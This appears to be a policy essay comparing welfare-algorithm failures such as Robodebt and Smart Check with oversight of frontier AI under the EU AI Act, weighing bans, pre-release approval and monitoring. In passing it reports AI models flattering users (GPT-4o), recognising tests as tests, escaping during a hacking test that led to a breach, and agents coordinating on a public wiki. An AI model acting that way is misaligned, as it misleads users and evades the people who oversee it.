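Amsterdam could drop Smart Check without losing welfare applicants to Rotterdam. AI companies do compete for users, and Florida's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing short to launch GPT-4o ahead of Google. But a government can put just as much pressure on itself, as Australia's did when it included Robodebt's expected savings in its budget.

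Competition matters more to what stopping achieves, because a rival may soon release a similar model, as the case of Claude Mythos showed. The lesson about having the courage to stop applies to companies too, but they should expect less from stopping alone.

### Lessons that survive the differences

Unrepresentative tests mislead in both settings for the same statistical reason. Smart Check's training cases and OpenAI's set of difficult prompts both differed too much from real use to predict it well. General-purpose models add a complication because they can also recognise an unrealistic test as a test.

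The Ombudsman had legal authority over Robodebt's officials and METR had none over OpenAI, but both reviewers relied on what the organisation under review gave them. A right to demand documents would have helped METR more than it helped the Ombudsman, who already had the crucial advice but needed an independent opinion on it.

For a finding to prevent harm, someone must also be able and willing to act on it. Advisers warned about SyRI, testers doubted the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI staff traced a security alarm to the hacking test two weeks before the breach. None of these warnings stopped the harm in time, whether the system was a formula, a score or a chatbot.

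### Two kinds of review in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has separate rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, many police tools, and AI that performs a safety function in certain products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

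| | High-risk systems | Most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the review | The maker, and the public body that uses the system | The developer |
| What it covers | Accuracy, bias and other technical requirements, plus effects on people's fundamental rights | Large-scale ("systemic") risks from the model |
| When duties start | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits; 2 August 2028 for products | 2 August 2025 |
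| What happens to older systems | Covered after a significant design change; those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 | Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Who enforces | Mostly national authorities | The European Commission, since 2 August 2026 |

The dates for older general-purpose models come from EUbusiness.

For listed uses, outside bodies assess only biometric systems, such as face recognition, so the maker of a welfare score assesses its own system. The public body then writes a fundamental-rights impact assessment, which should cover who will be affected and how they could be harmed. A broader assessment of this kind might have drawn Dutch officials' attention to the repayment rules.

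Since the amendments, the public body may fill in parts of this assessment by copying from or referring to its data protection assessment. This avoids duplication, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that it could become a shortcut that narrows the review to data protection. In the childcare case, a review limited to data protection might well have identified the use of nationality as a problem but missed the all-or-nothing debts.

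A city that starts using a welfare score in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, so it could score real applicants for nearly three years before then. Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the Act, which covers AI, because it applied a rule that people had written. However, the amendments let agencies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This removes one excuse for not testing, but it does not require agencies to test.

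Developers of the most capable models face duties earlier. They must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that they must document their safety tests and report serious incidents. No official has to approve a model before its release. The Commission prefers to start with dialogue. If a developer falls short, it can demand access to the model, require changes, order its withdrawal or impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

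Some harms could be covered by neither set of rules. Raman and colleagues observe that the code of practice for general-purpose models focuses more on serious incidents than on the combined effect of many biased answers. If a city turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for screening welfare applications, the city takes on the maker's duties for that tool. The chatbot's developer must then supply information about known failures and access for testing, but it can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of use.

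Enforcement will also depend on staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office had 145 people in July, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

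### Whether the Act covers a test

The Act has exemptions for research, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the rules cover a model that escapes. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree and think the Act covers only models already on the market.

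The official's reading lets the regulator act only after harm has happened, but there may be a basis for acting earlier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that view, a developer would have to assess a dangerous test before running it. The Commission was planning to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, but officially it had only asked both companies for information. Its decision will matter more for preventing another such breach than any rule about release.

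### The case for banning some uses

A ban makes sense when the objection would remain even if the system worked perfectly. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to scoring every applicant to find a few cheats, and greater accuracy would not remove that objection. A regulator enforcing a ban on a use does not have to predict error rates, trust a developer's tests or worry that a model has recognised it is being tested.

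The EU added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Legislators saw the harm as severe and the abuse as easy to carry out at scale, and it is hard to think of a benefit lost through the bans.

Even a ban is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. An app built to undress people in photographs is illegal outright, but an image generator with many legitimate uses is illegal only if it foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Regulators then have to judge whether the safeguards work, which requires the testing that a ban was meant to avoid.

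Bans can also come too early. If Colorado had banned risk scores in child welfare, nobody would have found evidence there that they can help children. A ban is the best choice when the purpose itself is wrong, but if people disagree about the effects, a trial is much better.

### The case for approval before release

Under most present arrangements, a reviewer who finds a problem has to persuade somebody to stop the release. Requiring approval would shift the burden of persuasion to the developer, which matters when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is. The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off would have had a much stronger position if unresolved doubts had delayed its release.

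Approval is also the only one of the three approaches that can prevent irreversible harm. Relins and Birks want the approving body to be independent of vendors, police and the ministers who have promised savings. They also want it to publish its methods and reasoning, because otherwise nobody could check its work. The American framework for reviewing new models lacks that safeguard because it is secret.

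A weak approval can do harm by giving a bad system official support. Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a false description, and Amsterdam's reviewers approved Smart Check. Approval would not have helped Hugging Face if it applied only at release.

Staff time limits how many models a regulator can review before deployment. Suppose one review takes five people 20 working days. The AI Office's 38 safety staff could complete about 83 a year if they did nothing else, but ten developers that each release one model or update a month would need 120 reviews a year. Because reviewing every update would leave too little time for the important ones, the case for requiring approval is strongest for the few models that might enable a catastrophe. For those models, approval should come before the developer runs its most dangerous tests.

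### The case for monitoring, limits and redress

People will use a general-purpose model in ways its developer did not foresee, so somebody has to monitor its use, as users did with GPT-4o's flattery. Monitoring also produces the evidence needed for approval. In the meantime, limits on use can restrict the riskiest abilities to vetted customers. Raman and colleagues note that public audits have sometimes led companies to change their models.

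The best version of this position is backed by law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The same article describes how hard it is to detect incidents early. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard. Four outside investigators counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received OpenAI's report, but would not say when the report arrived.

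Redress is the weakest safeguard. People cannot challenge a model they do not know about, those who believe a chatbot's flattery will not complain, and those who have died cannot be compensated.

For chatbots whose typical harms affect individuals and can be reversed, most of the effort should go to monitoring, backed by the power to withdraw the model. This offers much less protection once a developer has published a model for download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.
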